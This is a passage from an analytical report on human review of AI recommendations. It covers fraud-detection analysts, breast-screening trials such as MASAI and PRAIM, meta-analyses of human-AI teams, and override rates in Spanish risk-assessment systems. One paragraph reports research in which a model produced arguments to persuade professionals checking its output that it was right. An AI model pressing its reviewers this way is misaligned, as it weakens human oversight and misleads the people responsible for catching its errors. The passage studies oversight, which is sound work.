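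The score would still look harmful, however, so the analysts must have behaved differently in the two studies or the results partly reflect chance. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that an artificial mix of cases confuses people who expect the usual mix. The analysts in the earlier study called about 77% of payments legitimate when only half were, which fits that suggestion. But the 11-point fall in accuracy amounted to about 22 payments out of 200, and chance could easily have produced some of it. By 2022, the analysts had also done the exercise once before and could now escalate the payments they found hardest.

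Testing oversight on a batch that is half fraud shows how reviewers perform on a mix of cases they never see at work. With the real mix, however, accuracy can be misleading. Someone who approved every payment in the 2022 study would have been about 85% accurate, better than the analysts in any condition. A useful test therefore needs to account for the real costs of errors as well as use the real mix. It also needs a condition in which reviewers see only the score, because comparing "score plus explanation" with "no AI" can't separate the explanation's effect from the score's.

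Neither study settles how scores affect reviewers in general. Three analysts took part, and they got no feedback that might have helped them learn to use the explanations. Both studies also ran the conditions in the same order, so practice and tiredness could have affected the comparisons. Most payments scored between 500 and 617, so their scores differed little. A score of 950 might influence an analyst far more.

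### Counting the same evidence twice

Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model relied on the same signals as the analysts. If so, an analyst learns little from a high score that wasn't already clear from the payment data, but the score may feel like confirmation. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) reports MIT research in which people mistook repeated evidence for an independent second opinion.

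The invented fraud queue shows how large this error could be. Fraud accounts for 15% of held payments, so the odds of fraud are 15 to 85. Suppose a new address and a new phone together are three times as common among frauds as among honest payments. Multiplying the odds by three gives 45 to 85, or a 35% chance of fraud. If the AI raised its score because of the same address and phone, the analyst should stay at 35%. An analyst who treats the score as separate evidence of the same strength counts the address and phone twice, multiplies by three again, and wrongly concludes that fraud is more likely than not, at 61%.

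A feature-attribution explanation could help here because it would show that the score is based on the address and the phone, but the analyst would still have to realise what that means.

### Rationales written by a language model

A language model can turn the bare list of features into a fluent argument. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested such arguments on 228 people who screened 48 real entries to a social-impact challenge run by MIT Solve. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw the AI's pass-or-reject recommendation for each entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely than those working alone to agree with the AI, especially when it recommended rejection. Those who read rationales made no better decisions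 than those who saw only the recommendation.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that the 2026 version of the paper goes further, finding that the rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the AI's mistaken rejections and so turn down proposals that an expert panel would have advanced. The rationales also reduced what the researchers call productive overrides, in which a person correctly rejects the AI's advice. The researchers think the evaluators read the persuasive text instead of checking the proposal, which would be automation bias.

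The usual statistics, such as the override rate, might not reveal this. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a software company's article about the study, reports that people agreed with the AI roughly 75% of the time both with and without rationales, compared with 54% among people who never saw its advice. If those figures are right, the rationales changed which recommendations people followed much more than how many.

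Nobody knows which early-stage ideas will succeed, so a "wrong" rejection in this study means one that four experts disagreed with. The 2025 paper reported that people with rationales did better than people without AI, but the later version reported that only bare recommendations improved decisions. In both versions, adding the rationale to the recommendation brought no benefit.

It is unclear how far the results apply to fraud. Okoone says the researchers see fraud detection as a setting where rationales might usefully encourage caution. In the invented fraud queue, persuasive reasons for blocking might help analysts stop more fraud, but would also make it harder for them to overrule the AI on the 25 honest payments it wrongly recommends blocking each day.

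### When an explanation can be checked

According to the subtitle of *In Search of Verifiability*, a 2023 paper, explanations rarely enable a person and an AI together to outperform each alone. The paper argues that explanations help only insofar as they let a person verify the AI's answer. An outline on a mammogram in the invented breast-screening programme does reasonably well by this standard, because the radiologist can look at the outlined spot. The explanation "Card in use for six years" does poorly, because the analyst can confirm that it is true without learning whether the customer or a thief placed the order.

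The effort of checking an AI's answer also matters. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people could check an AI's answer about a passage either by reading the passage or by working through the AI's summary and explanation. Both were equally hard, and people tended to accept the answer without doing either. In interviews with Amarasinghe and colleagues, the fraud analysts wanted explanations they could quickly compare with the rest of the payment data, along with a record of how accurate similar explanations had been.

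Expert knowledge may help people judge an explanation. DHInsights reported in 2026 on an experiment in which explanations from a language model did not make physicians detectably more accurate than the AI's prediction alone did, but did bring their confidence closer to how often they were right. This is useful because a doctor who knows when to doubt a diagnosis can ask for help. But the fraud analysts were also experts, and their confidence rose even though their decisions did not improve.

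An explanation can also give reviewers a good reason to override recommendations without making their overrides more accurate. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a study in which people overrode recommendations 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted gender instead of facts relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. A reviewer who knows that a model used gender still doesn't know which of its recommendations are wrong.

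*When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants used an AI's predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans. Chan found that people avoid looking at an algorithm's reasons when doing so would cause them moral discomfort. If reviewers have to click a button to see an explanation, they may therefore skip it in the cases where it matters most.

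### When the AI prepares the case file

Reviewers normally see a score or rationale alongside the original evidence. Newer fraud tools, such as Shuster and colleagues' language-model agents, also gather the evidence and write up the case. WorkFusion's AI agent Isaac is a commercial example. According to FinTech Global, it collects data from the bank's systems and outside suppliers, assesses the payment with rules and decision trees, and writes a report that lists the anomalies and recommends an action.

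Suppose such a tool prepares the file on the invented camera payment. It reports that the card is six years old, the billing address matches and the customer has bought electronics before, but it leaves out that someone changed the phone number on the account the previous day. Every sentence in the file is true, but an analyst who reads it carefully will still release the payment. The investigators in Michigan faced a similar problem with the averaged wages in their files.

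This makes it hard to call the analyst's judgement a second opinion. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) draw on a distinction between overseers who form their judgement independently and those who base it partly on the system's own account of the case. They argue that overseers need some independence from a system to assess it effectively, and that relying on its account erodes that independence.

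The experiment with analysts and a coding agent suggests that a series of small choices can strongly shape a conclusion. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that participants usually chose the option the agent favoured on each question of method. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's favoured options alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. A fraud tool makes comparable choices when it selects which accounts to search and which anomalies to mention, and the analyst may never learn that it made them.

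FinTech Global's article reports that one bank's analysts cut their manual research by more than 70% and handled two to three times as many cases. These are the vendor's figures, and they do not show whether the analysts caught more or fewer errors. At three times the volume, a lone analyst in the invented queue would have 24 seconds for each payment instead of 72. That might be enough time to read a summary, but not to open the account history and find the changed phone number.

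A prepared file can still be better than the analyst's own search. A hurried analyst might never have opened the account history, and software can search more systems than a person has time for. The bank can preserve some of its analysts' independence by linking every statement to the original record and having analysts investigate a small random sample of payments from scratch before they read the file. Links alone aren't enough, because they lead only to evidence that the tool included.

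People can still be misled when a system gives them balanced evidence instead of a recommendation. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested a design that showed people the evidence for and against each possible answer about a house's price and let them decide. When the evidence pointed to the wrong answer, many participants chose it.

### Showing how uncertain the system is

Showing the AI's uncertainty gives the reviewer a reason to check some cases more closely than others. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it gave a written explanation and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated probability of being right. The researchers warned of a "persuasion paradox" in the first version of their paper, but dropped that language in the revised version because the differences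 between the four kinds of support they tested narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). They concluded that no single kind works best everywhere. The probability display looks promising, but a bank would have to test it on its own analysts.

The probability also has to match how often the AI is right. Across 100 cases where it gives a probability of 90%, it should be right in about 90. Even then, showing the probability does not protect against a fraud that the system misses completely, because the AI will give the wrong answer a high probability.

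The wording can mislead too. Suppose the AI puts the chance of fraud on a payment at 30%. It could tell the analyst "release, 70% sure", which sounds reassuring. But by Amarasinghe and colleagues' weights, releasing a fraud costs three times the payment's value and blocking an honest payment costs 0.8 times. If p is the chance of fraud, blocking is cheaper whenever:

3 × p > 0.8 × (1 − p), which means p > 21%

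A 30% chance of fraud is above the bank's 21% threshold, so the merchant should block the payment or escalate it, even though the customer is probably honest. An analyst who sees both figures can make that decision. If the screen says "70% sure" instead, the analyst has almost the same information but is likely to approve the payment.

### When disagreeing takes more work

An interface can discourage overrides without giving the reviewer any information about the case. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend cases and actions to immigration officials. Documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International show that officials must write an explanation if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept it. The Home Office says that officials remain responsible for the decisions.

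If the invented fraud queue had the same rule and each explanation took 45 seconds, an analyst who correctly overrode all 40 wrong recommendations would spend half an hour writing. Accepting all 400 recommendations would require no writing. Sterz and colleagues' warning about override reports applies here, because an unsure analyst near the end of a shift can save time by agreeing.

Checking takes effort even before anyone has to write anything, and finding each error takes more effort as the AI improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research showing that firms must pay people more to stay vigilant when errors are rare. In the invented queue, checking all 330 "release" recommendations at 72 seconds each takes 6.6 hours and could reveal 15 frauds, or one every 26 minutes. If the AI improved until only 5 of the 330 were wrong, finding each fraud would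 take the analyst 79 minutes.

Conversational systems can also make review harder. Harvard's D^3 Institute describes research in which professionals tried to validate a model's output and the model generated arguments to persuade them that its answer was right. A reviewer who questions such a system has to weigh those arguments as well as examine the case.

There is a reasonable case for asking more of reviewers who override. About 90% of the AI's recommendations in the invented queue are right, so a careless override does more harm on average than a careless acceptance, and written reasons can reveal faults in the model. But requiring reasons for the 360 correct acceptances too would take another four and a half hours a day and probably produce a lot of copied text. The bank could instead ask for one quick choice in every case, such as which fact decided it, and require a written reason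 for a random tenth of decisions, whether accepted or overridden. At 45 seconds each, those 40 reasons would take the same half hour, and reviewers could no longer avoid them by agreeing with the AI.

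## Whether the person and the AI together do better than either alone

A bank that wants to know whether its analysts and its AI work well together can compare an analyst using the AI with the analyst alone or with the AI alone. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Two criteria of success

One criterion is that the pair beats the AI alone. If it doesn't, the bank is paying analysts who don't improve on the AI's decisions. The other is that the pair does at least as well as the person alone, since otherwise the bank would be better off without the AI.

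The table shows four invented teams of analysts. The AI is right about 90% of payments, as in the invented fraud queue.

| Invented team | Analysts alone | AI alone | Analysts with the AI | Beats the AI alone? | No worse than the analysts alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 90% | 88% | No | Yes |
| B | 95% | 90% | 92% | Yes | No |
| C | 85% | 90% | 94% | Yes | Yes |
| D | 88% | 90% | 86% | No | No |

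Team A does better with the AI than without it, but the bank would get more payments right by letting the AI decide alone. Team B does better than the AI alone, but would do better still without its help. The criteria conflict whenever the pair's accuracy falls between the person's and the AI's, as one would expect if people move part of the way towards the AI's answer. A bank can't tell whether it has team A or team C from a study that measures only assisted and unassisted people.

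### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence that a pair can do no worse than people alone comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish breast-screening programme. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure for women in the AI group:

1. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had set the scale so that about a tenth of mammograms would get each score.
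2. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9. Two radiologists read each one that scored 10, and the second could see the first one's assessment.
3. The radiologist saw the score from the start but read the images without the AI's marks. At the end of the reading, the radiologist switched the marks on, if there were any. The AI marked suspicious spots only on mammograms that scored 8 or more.
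4. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her, or sent a difficult case to a consensus meeting.

The software also labelled the top 1% "extra high risk", and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

Radiologists therefore saw the marks only after making an initial judgement, but they saw the score beforehand. Lång and colleagues deliberately showed the score first to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists who knew the score to miss fewer cancers in high-risk mammograms and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones.

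The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the readings, recalls and cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added the results from two years of follow-up.

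| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. The main worry was that fewer readings would lead to more missed cancers, so the trial's primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's final scheduled screening. Some were visible on the mammogram, and others grew afterwards.

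MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is no worse than the existing one by more than a limit set beforehand. Here the limit was 20% more interval cancers. The AI group had 0.88 times the comparison group's rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The whole confidence interval is below 1.20, so the AI-supported method passed. But the confidence interval also includes 1, so the difference of 11 cancers between two groups of 53,000 could easily be chance, and the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Even so, Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has the subtitle "Fewer missed cancer cases", and a Barcelona radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called the 12% reduction clinically relevant.

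The evidence for a gain in sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031). Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that were found at screening, which was 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group has 65 more. Some of that difference may be chance. The rest would be cancers that, without AI, would have surfaced at a later screening or never. Finding a small invasive tumour early may save a life, but finding a tumour that would never have caused harm leads to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis.

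Despite their instructions, the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women the software labelled extra high risk. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, 490 had that label. The radiologists recalled 189 of them, and 136 of those had cancer.

MASAI compared the pair with two radiologists, which is a harder test than comparing it with one. But the AI did not decide alone in any group, so the trial cannot show whether the pair does better than the AI. Dembrower and colleagues' Stockholm trial came closer to testing this. By its figures, adding one radiologist to the AI would have found 15 more cancers than the AI alone, but would also have led to 695 more recalls. But even in the "AI alone" calculation, two radiologists at a consensus meeting had decided which women to recall.

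### Germany's PRAIM study and its safety net

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports PRAIM, a German study in which radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of the two readers used it and 5.7 when neither did, after statistical adjustment. They recalled women at about the same rate either way.

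The adjustment matters because radiologists did not choose at random which mammograms to read with the AI software. Some used it to read the mammograms it had tagged "normal" and then switched to their old software for the rest, which moved cancers into the comparison group. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. Their result held up in several checks, but MASAI did not need this correction.

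In the PRAIM mammography study, an AI alert called the safety net prompted radiologists to reconsider mammograms they had called unsuspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts, accepted just under half and rejected the other 1,156. About 19% of the accepted alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts should have done so, because finding out takes two or three years of follow-up. If even 2% of them were cancers, radiologists dismissed about 23 correct warnings.

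In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres, with records of any cancers found later. The AI replaced the second reader, and pairs of specialists settled the cases that needed arbitration. The specialists overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI. Of those women, 13 had cancers that the original screening had found, 28 had interval cancers, and 52 had cancers found at the next round three years later. The first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers before arbitration, and 8.8% were still marked for recall afterwards.

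Arbitration also cleared roughly 3,900 women without cancer, raising specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%. In 36 of the 84 overruled cases where experts had recorded the cancer's location, the AI had correctly recalled the woman but failed to mark the cancer. A specialist who checked the marked spot and found nothing had good grounds to dismiss the flag. The final decisions were no worse than those of two human readers, but they lost most of the AI's advantage in flagging cancers diagnosed later.

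### Why good programmes and strong automation bias can coexist

Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists did far worse when a suggestion was wrong, so these results may seem surprising. Part of the explanation is how often the AI is wrong. If *w* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, the pair's accuracy is:

accuracy = (1 − *w*) × accuracy with correct recommendations + *w* × accuracy with wrong ones

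A hypothetical radiologist is right 60% of the time alone, 80% of the time when given a correct AI suggestion and 20% of the time when given a wrong one. If 30% of the suggestions are wrong, the radiologist is right 62% of the time with the AI, hardly better than alone. If 5% are wrong, the figure is 77%. The radiologist does better with the AI than without it as long as fewer than a third of its suggestions are wrong. So a reviewer who is badly biased toward the AI's suggestions can still meet the criterion of doing no worse than the person alone. But an AI that is right 95% of the time would do 18 percentage points better by itself than this radiologist does using it.

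The threshold also determines which errors are possible. In MASAI, 7.2% of the mammograms in the AI group scored 10, but radiologists recalled only 2.1% of the women. They must have known that most high scores were false alarms, and a reviewer who expects false alarms has a reason to check. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, most of the suggestions were right, and nothing distinguished the wrong ones.

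When an AI wrongly flags a healthy woman, other people often get a chance to correct it. In MASAI, two radiologists read the highest-scoring mammograms, and in PRAIM, an accepted alert led to a consensus conference before anyone recalled the woman. The radiologists in the experiment decided alone. They also had to choose among several categories, and a choice one category too high or too low counted as an error even if it would not have changed what happened to the patient.

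Errors of omission are different, because usually only one radiologist in MASAI read a scan with a low score. But radiologists had few chances to make these errors. Of the first 39,996 women in the AI group, 30,464 had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found six cancers among them. If they had missed all six by relying on the scores, they would have found 238 cancers instead of 244. If they had missed every cancer with a score below 10, they would still have found 208, compared with 203 in the group without AI.

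That calculation is a reason to read the trial cautiously, because the number of cancers found at screening would have looked acceptable even if the radiologists had contributed nothing on 92% of the mammograms. The 36 extra misses might have shown up later as interval cancers, but so few would be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

Neither MASAI nor PRAIM gave radiologists deliberately wrong advice, so neither can show how many of the AI's errors radiologists would catch or whether they would notice the software breaking down. Most readers in MASAI had more than five years' experience, and all worked at a single unit with one AI product. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could lead to over-reliance over time. A larger trial now starting in England will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast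 cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Syntheses across many tasks

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and measured differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

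The average combines gains and losses. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the pair did better than either alone where people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). The losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023, so by 2024 it was unclear whether the finding would last.

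In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search for, read and combine the results of 420 papers, almost none of which were in an earlier review. As in that review, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The gain over people alone was 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average assisted person ahead of about 70% of unassisted people. The shortfall against the better of the two was 0.35 standard deviations.

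The second number has limitations. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, and those experiments may be unusual. Choosing the better performer after seeing the results also slightly overstates that performer's ability, especially in small studies. The new analysis covers only generative AI, such as language models, so its results don't apply directly to a fraud score. But the earlier analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI, and its results agree with the new ones.

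Vaccaro and colleagues also found that pairs did better in experiments that divided the work, for example by giving the person and the AI different parts of a task. Pairs outperformed people alone by more in experiments that included explanations, whereas explanations did not improve decisions in the fraud studies. Vaccaro and colleagues found both patterns by comparing different experiments, so other differences between those experiments could explain them.

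Individual studies also show the AI alone doing better than the assisted expert. In the diagnostic trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors with access to it. The AI that helped the veterinary radiologists was slightly more accurate than they were.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models mathematically how adding a person can make decisions better or worse than the AI's alone. The person has some information that the AI lacks, but also double-counts the evidence they both have. When the AI is mediocre, the benefit of the person's extra information can outweigh the harm from mistakes in combining it. As the AI improves, that information matters less, and in the model the AI alone eventually does best.

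### The argument for removing the reviewer

If these findings hold for a particular system, it is natural to ask why a person should still decide. The argument for removing the reviewer runs like this:

1. The AI alone makes better decisions than the reviewer alone.
2. The reviewer using the AI makes worse decisions than the AI alone.
3. No affordable change to the arrangement would reverse this.
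4. Nothing else the reviewer provides is worth the loss.
5. So the organisation should let the AI decide.

According to IT之家, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla predicted in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in September 2026 that AI working alone will give better care in cognitive medical work than doctors with or without AI. They also expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors who rely on it lose skills. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, replied that some of the studies they cite were only simulations and that some contradict their conclusion.

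It is increasingly plausible that the AI is better than the reviewer, at least in tests. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. But average performance is a poor guide to how well an AI will do in a particular workplace. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of AI reading mammograms alone. The average AUC, which is the probability that the AI scores a random mammogram with cancer higher than a random one without, was 0.89, but the paper estimates that the AUC in a new programme could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. In a related analysis, AI alone wrongly flagged 7.6% of women without cancer, about five times the false positive rate in either group of the MASAI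 trial. The paper concludes that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader and to sort cases, but not to replace the radiologist.

**The pair is worse than the AI.** An AI that is better than the person isn't necessarily better than the pair, because a weaker reviewer can still catch some of the AI's errors. Whether the pair is worse also depends on what each error costs. In the invented fraud queue, suppose an analyst stops 12 of the 15 frauds that the AI would release but also blocks 22 honest payments that it would release. The pair gets 350 payments right and the AI alone gets 360. If every payment is worth $100, then by the merchant's cost estimates from the fraud experiments, stopping the frauds saves $3,600 and blocking the honest payments costs $1,760, so the analyst saves $1,840 a day despite lowering accuracy.

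The premise that no affordable change would help is the weakest, because few organisations have tried many arrangements. The bank could ask a second analyst to settle disagreements, or send analysts only the kinds of payment on which they do better than the AI. If a model describes how people combine evidence badly, that is also a reason to stop asking them to combine it, for instance by having the person and the AI judge separately.

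The fourth premise, that the reviewer provides nothing else of sufficient value, draws the most objections.

### Malfunctions and changed conditions

The most common objection is that a reviewer protects against a breakdown, but reviewers can introduce more errors on normal days than they prevent during breakdowns. Suppose the analysts in the invented queue reduce the number of correct decisions by ten on a normal day. On a day when the AI malfunctions and gets only 200 payments right, they raise the total to 280. The analysts then increase the number of correct decisions overall only if the AI malfunctions on more than one day in nine. If malfunctions were rarer, using the analysts would be justified only if the errors in a malfunction were much more harmful than ordinary ones.

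This also assumes that reviewers notice when the AI gets worse. In the heart-sound experiment, few participants mentioned the decline, though by the end the AI was wrong every time. Sánchez describes a deployed sepsis model whose decline had not been exposed by routine use. It performed poorly when outsiders tested it, with an AUC of 0.63. A doctor may spot one absurd prediction, but a gradual loss of accuracy shows up only across many patients, so someone who analyses all the results together is more likely to notice it.

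People are much more useful when the AI's failure is obvious. In MASAI, the software failed to analyse 342 women's mammograms, so radiologists read them in the ordinary way. But people need to stay in practice to serve as a backup. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors' detection of precancerous growths during colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. The study only compared periods before and after, which is a weak design, but if the effect is real, a reviewer who relies on AI every day becomes a less reliable backup each year.

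Conditions also change without any fault in the system, as when thieves adapt to a fraud model or a hospital buys new scanners. Upgrading the software also changes what its recommendations mean. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of the software family used in MASAI on the same Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave its top score, 10, to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to about the same share of interval cancers. A radiologist who had learned how far to trust a 10 from the older version would have to relearn this for the newer one.

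Evidence that the AI was better last year is not enough to justify removing the reviewer permanently. The AI can get worse, and if nobody judges any cases, the organisation loses one way of finding out. This is a strong reason to keep people judging some cases, but a random sample could be enough.

### Accountability and the right to contest

Lång and colleagues argue that leaving the recall decision to a radiologist is a practical way to meet medical and legal requirements, because it is unclear who would be responsible if an AI read mammograms alone. Sánchez similarly contrasts a licensed doctor, whom a patient can identify, with responsibility spread among the developer, the hospital and the user.

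But the person whose name is on a decision may not deserve the blame for it. On Sterz and colleagues' account, a reviewer without the time or information to catch an error is not morally responsible for it, and Green complained that such reviewers shield the people who chose the system. A hospital could instead make a senior doctor answerable for the AI's threshold, its error rates and the decision to keep using it. That would put responsibility on someone with the power to change the system, although in many places the law would have to change first.

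The GDPR gives people the right to contest some automated decisions. That right requires a person with the authority to reverse the decision, but that person need not have made it originally. A bank could let its AI block payments and have analysts review only the cases where customers object. The analysts might be more useful there because each customer brings information that the AI didn't have. In Michigan, contacting claimants provided such information for some of the false fraud findings.

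Contesting a decision works only when the person affected knows that something has gone wrong. A customer whose card stops working at the till will probably call the bank. A woman whose cancer the AI missed is told that her mammogram was normal, so she has no reason to object. The right to contest is therefore a reasonable substitute for reviewing a payment before it is blocked, but a poor one for reviewing a mammogram before the result is sent.

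It is usually possible to have people review some cases and leave the rest to the AI. The PRAIM researchers calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the 57% of mammograms that the AI tagged as normal. The AI group's cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the comparison group's, instead of 17.6%, and its recall rate would have been 15% lower, instead of 2.5%. The programme would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among the AI group's tagged mammograms, but radiologists would have read fewer than half as many mammograms. Whether that is a good trade depends partly on what the radiologists would do with the time saved.

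## Measuring how reviewers use recommendations

A bank that wants to know whether its analysts catch the AI's errors will probably start with the override rate, because its software already logs every override. But that number adds good overrides to bad ones. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and *f* the share of right ones that the reviewer overrides, then:

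override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

A good reviewer has a high *d* and a low *f*, but the log contains only the total number of overrides. Suppose two analysts, Alma and Boris, each review the invented fraud queue, where 40 of the AI's 400 recommendations are wrong, so *e* is 10%. Alma overrides 80% of the wrong recommendations (32 of 40) and none of the right ones. Boris overrides 10% of the wrong ones (4 of 40) and 7.8% of the right ones (28 of 360). Each overrides 32 recommendations, or 8%. Alma gets 392 payments right, while Boris gets 336 right, 24 fewer than the AI would alone.

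### The most errors a reviewer can have caught

The override rate can still expose weak oversight. Since *f* can't be negative, *e* × *d* can't be larger than the override rate, which means:

*d* ≤ override rate ÷ *e*

If analysts override 2% of recommendations and 10% are wrong, they catch at most 20% of the errors. In the invented queue of 400 recommendations a day, analysts override 8. Even if all 8 overrides are correct, 32 of the 40 errors get through.

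A very low override rate is a warning sign, but no similar calculation can show that a reviewer with a higher rate is catching errors. By this formula, Boris could have caught up to 80% of the errors, but he caught 10%. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) likewise warns that a high correction rate doesn't establish good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases as well.

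The bank should also calculate the limit separately for each kind of recommendation. Suppose an analyst overrides 20 of the AI's 70 recommendations to block and none of its 330 recommendations to release. The overall override rate is 5%, so the analyst could have caught half of the errors. But all 15 frauds that the AI recommended releasing went through.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a proposal for overseeing AI in software security, suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing". That is too strong for a short period, because an analyst who handles 20 payments has a 12% chance of encountering no errors. An analyst could also examine every payment and still miss every error. Over a month, though, an analyst with no overrides would have let about 800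 errors through, and the bank should find out why.

Where most flags are false alarms, override rates are high and the limit is almost useless. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) cites research in which clinicians dismissed, on average, about 90% of the warnings that interrupted them in clinical software, with individual studies ranging from 49% to 96%. In the invented screening programme, a radiologist who dismisses 90 of the 100 flags might have recalled all five women with cancer or none of them.

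### Acceptance rates in Spain

The 95% acceptance rate quoted for VioGén, the Spanish police system that grades a woman's risk of further violence from a partner or former partner, comes from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), the audit that the EDPS cites, repeats the figure. It is unclear what the figure measures, because Eticas first writes that the risk score stays unchanged 95% of the time, and then that 95% of officers decided not to change it. These are different claims. If every officer changed one score in twenty, 95% of scores would stay the same but no officer would have accepted them all.

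Eticas concludes that officers are handing their judgement over to the system. However, Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, explains that officers can raise the risk level but cannot lower it. If that rule already applied when Zurita Bayona collected the data, the 95% includes every case in which an officer thought the score was too high but could not lower it.

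A rough calculation suggests that even an officer with excellent judgement would change few of VioGén's ratings. In a later study of 7,147 reports to the police, which Martínez Garay summarises, 14.3% of cases led to a new report within about ten months. VioGén had rated 79% of these cases as medium risk or higher. It had rated the other 21% too low, and these were about 3% of all cases. An officer who foresaw every new report and raised only the ratings that were too low would have left 97% of all ratings unchanged. The study used a particular version of the form and counted only violence that reached the police, so 97% isn't a target. But the calculation shows that officers could agree with VioGén 95% of the time whether they were using excellent judgement or none at all.

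Prisons in Catalonia have used another system, RisCanvi, since 2009 to estimate the risk that inmates will reoffend. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* reports that staff change its results in less than 5% of cases, and treats this as evidence that human intervention is missing. If at least 10% of the results were wrong, staff could have corrected no more than half of them. The formula for the override rate works for a payment that is either honest or fraudulent, but for a risk score somebody first has to decide what counts as an error, because whether a man reoffends doesn't settle whether 40% was the right estimate of his risk.

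A recommendation may also continue to influence decisions after a logged override. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes reported cases in which staff lowered a high RisCanvi score and gave their reasons, but prosecutors still cited the tool's score to oppose release. The paper also cites research in which risk assessments were most accurate when trained staff could overrule the model, so even a few overrides may be valuable.

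### What reviewers do when they disagree with the AI

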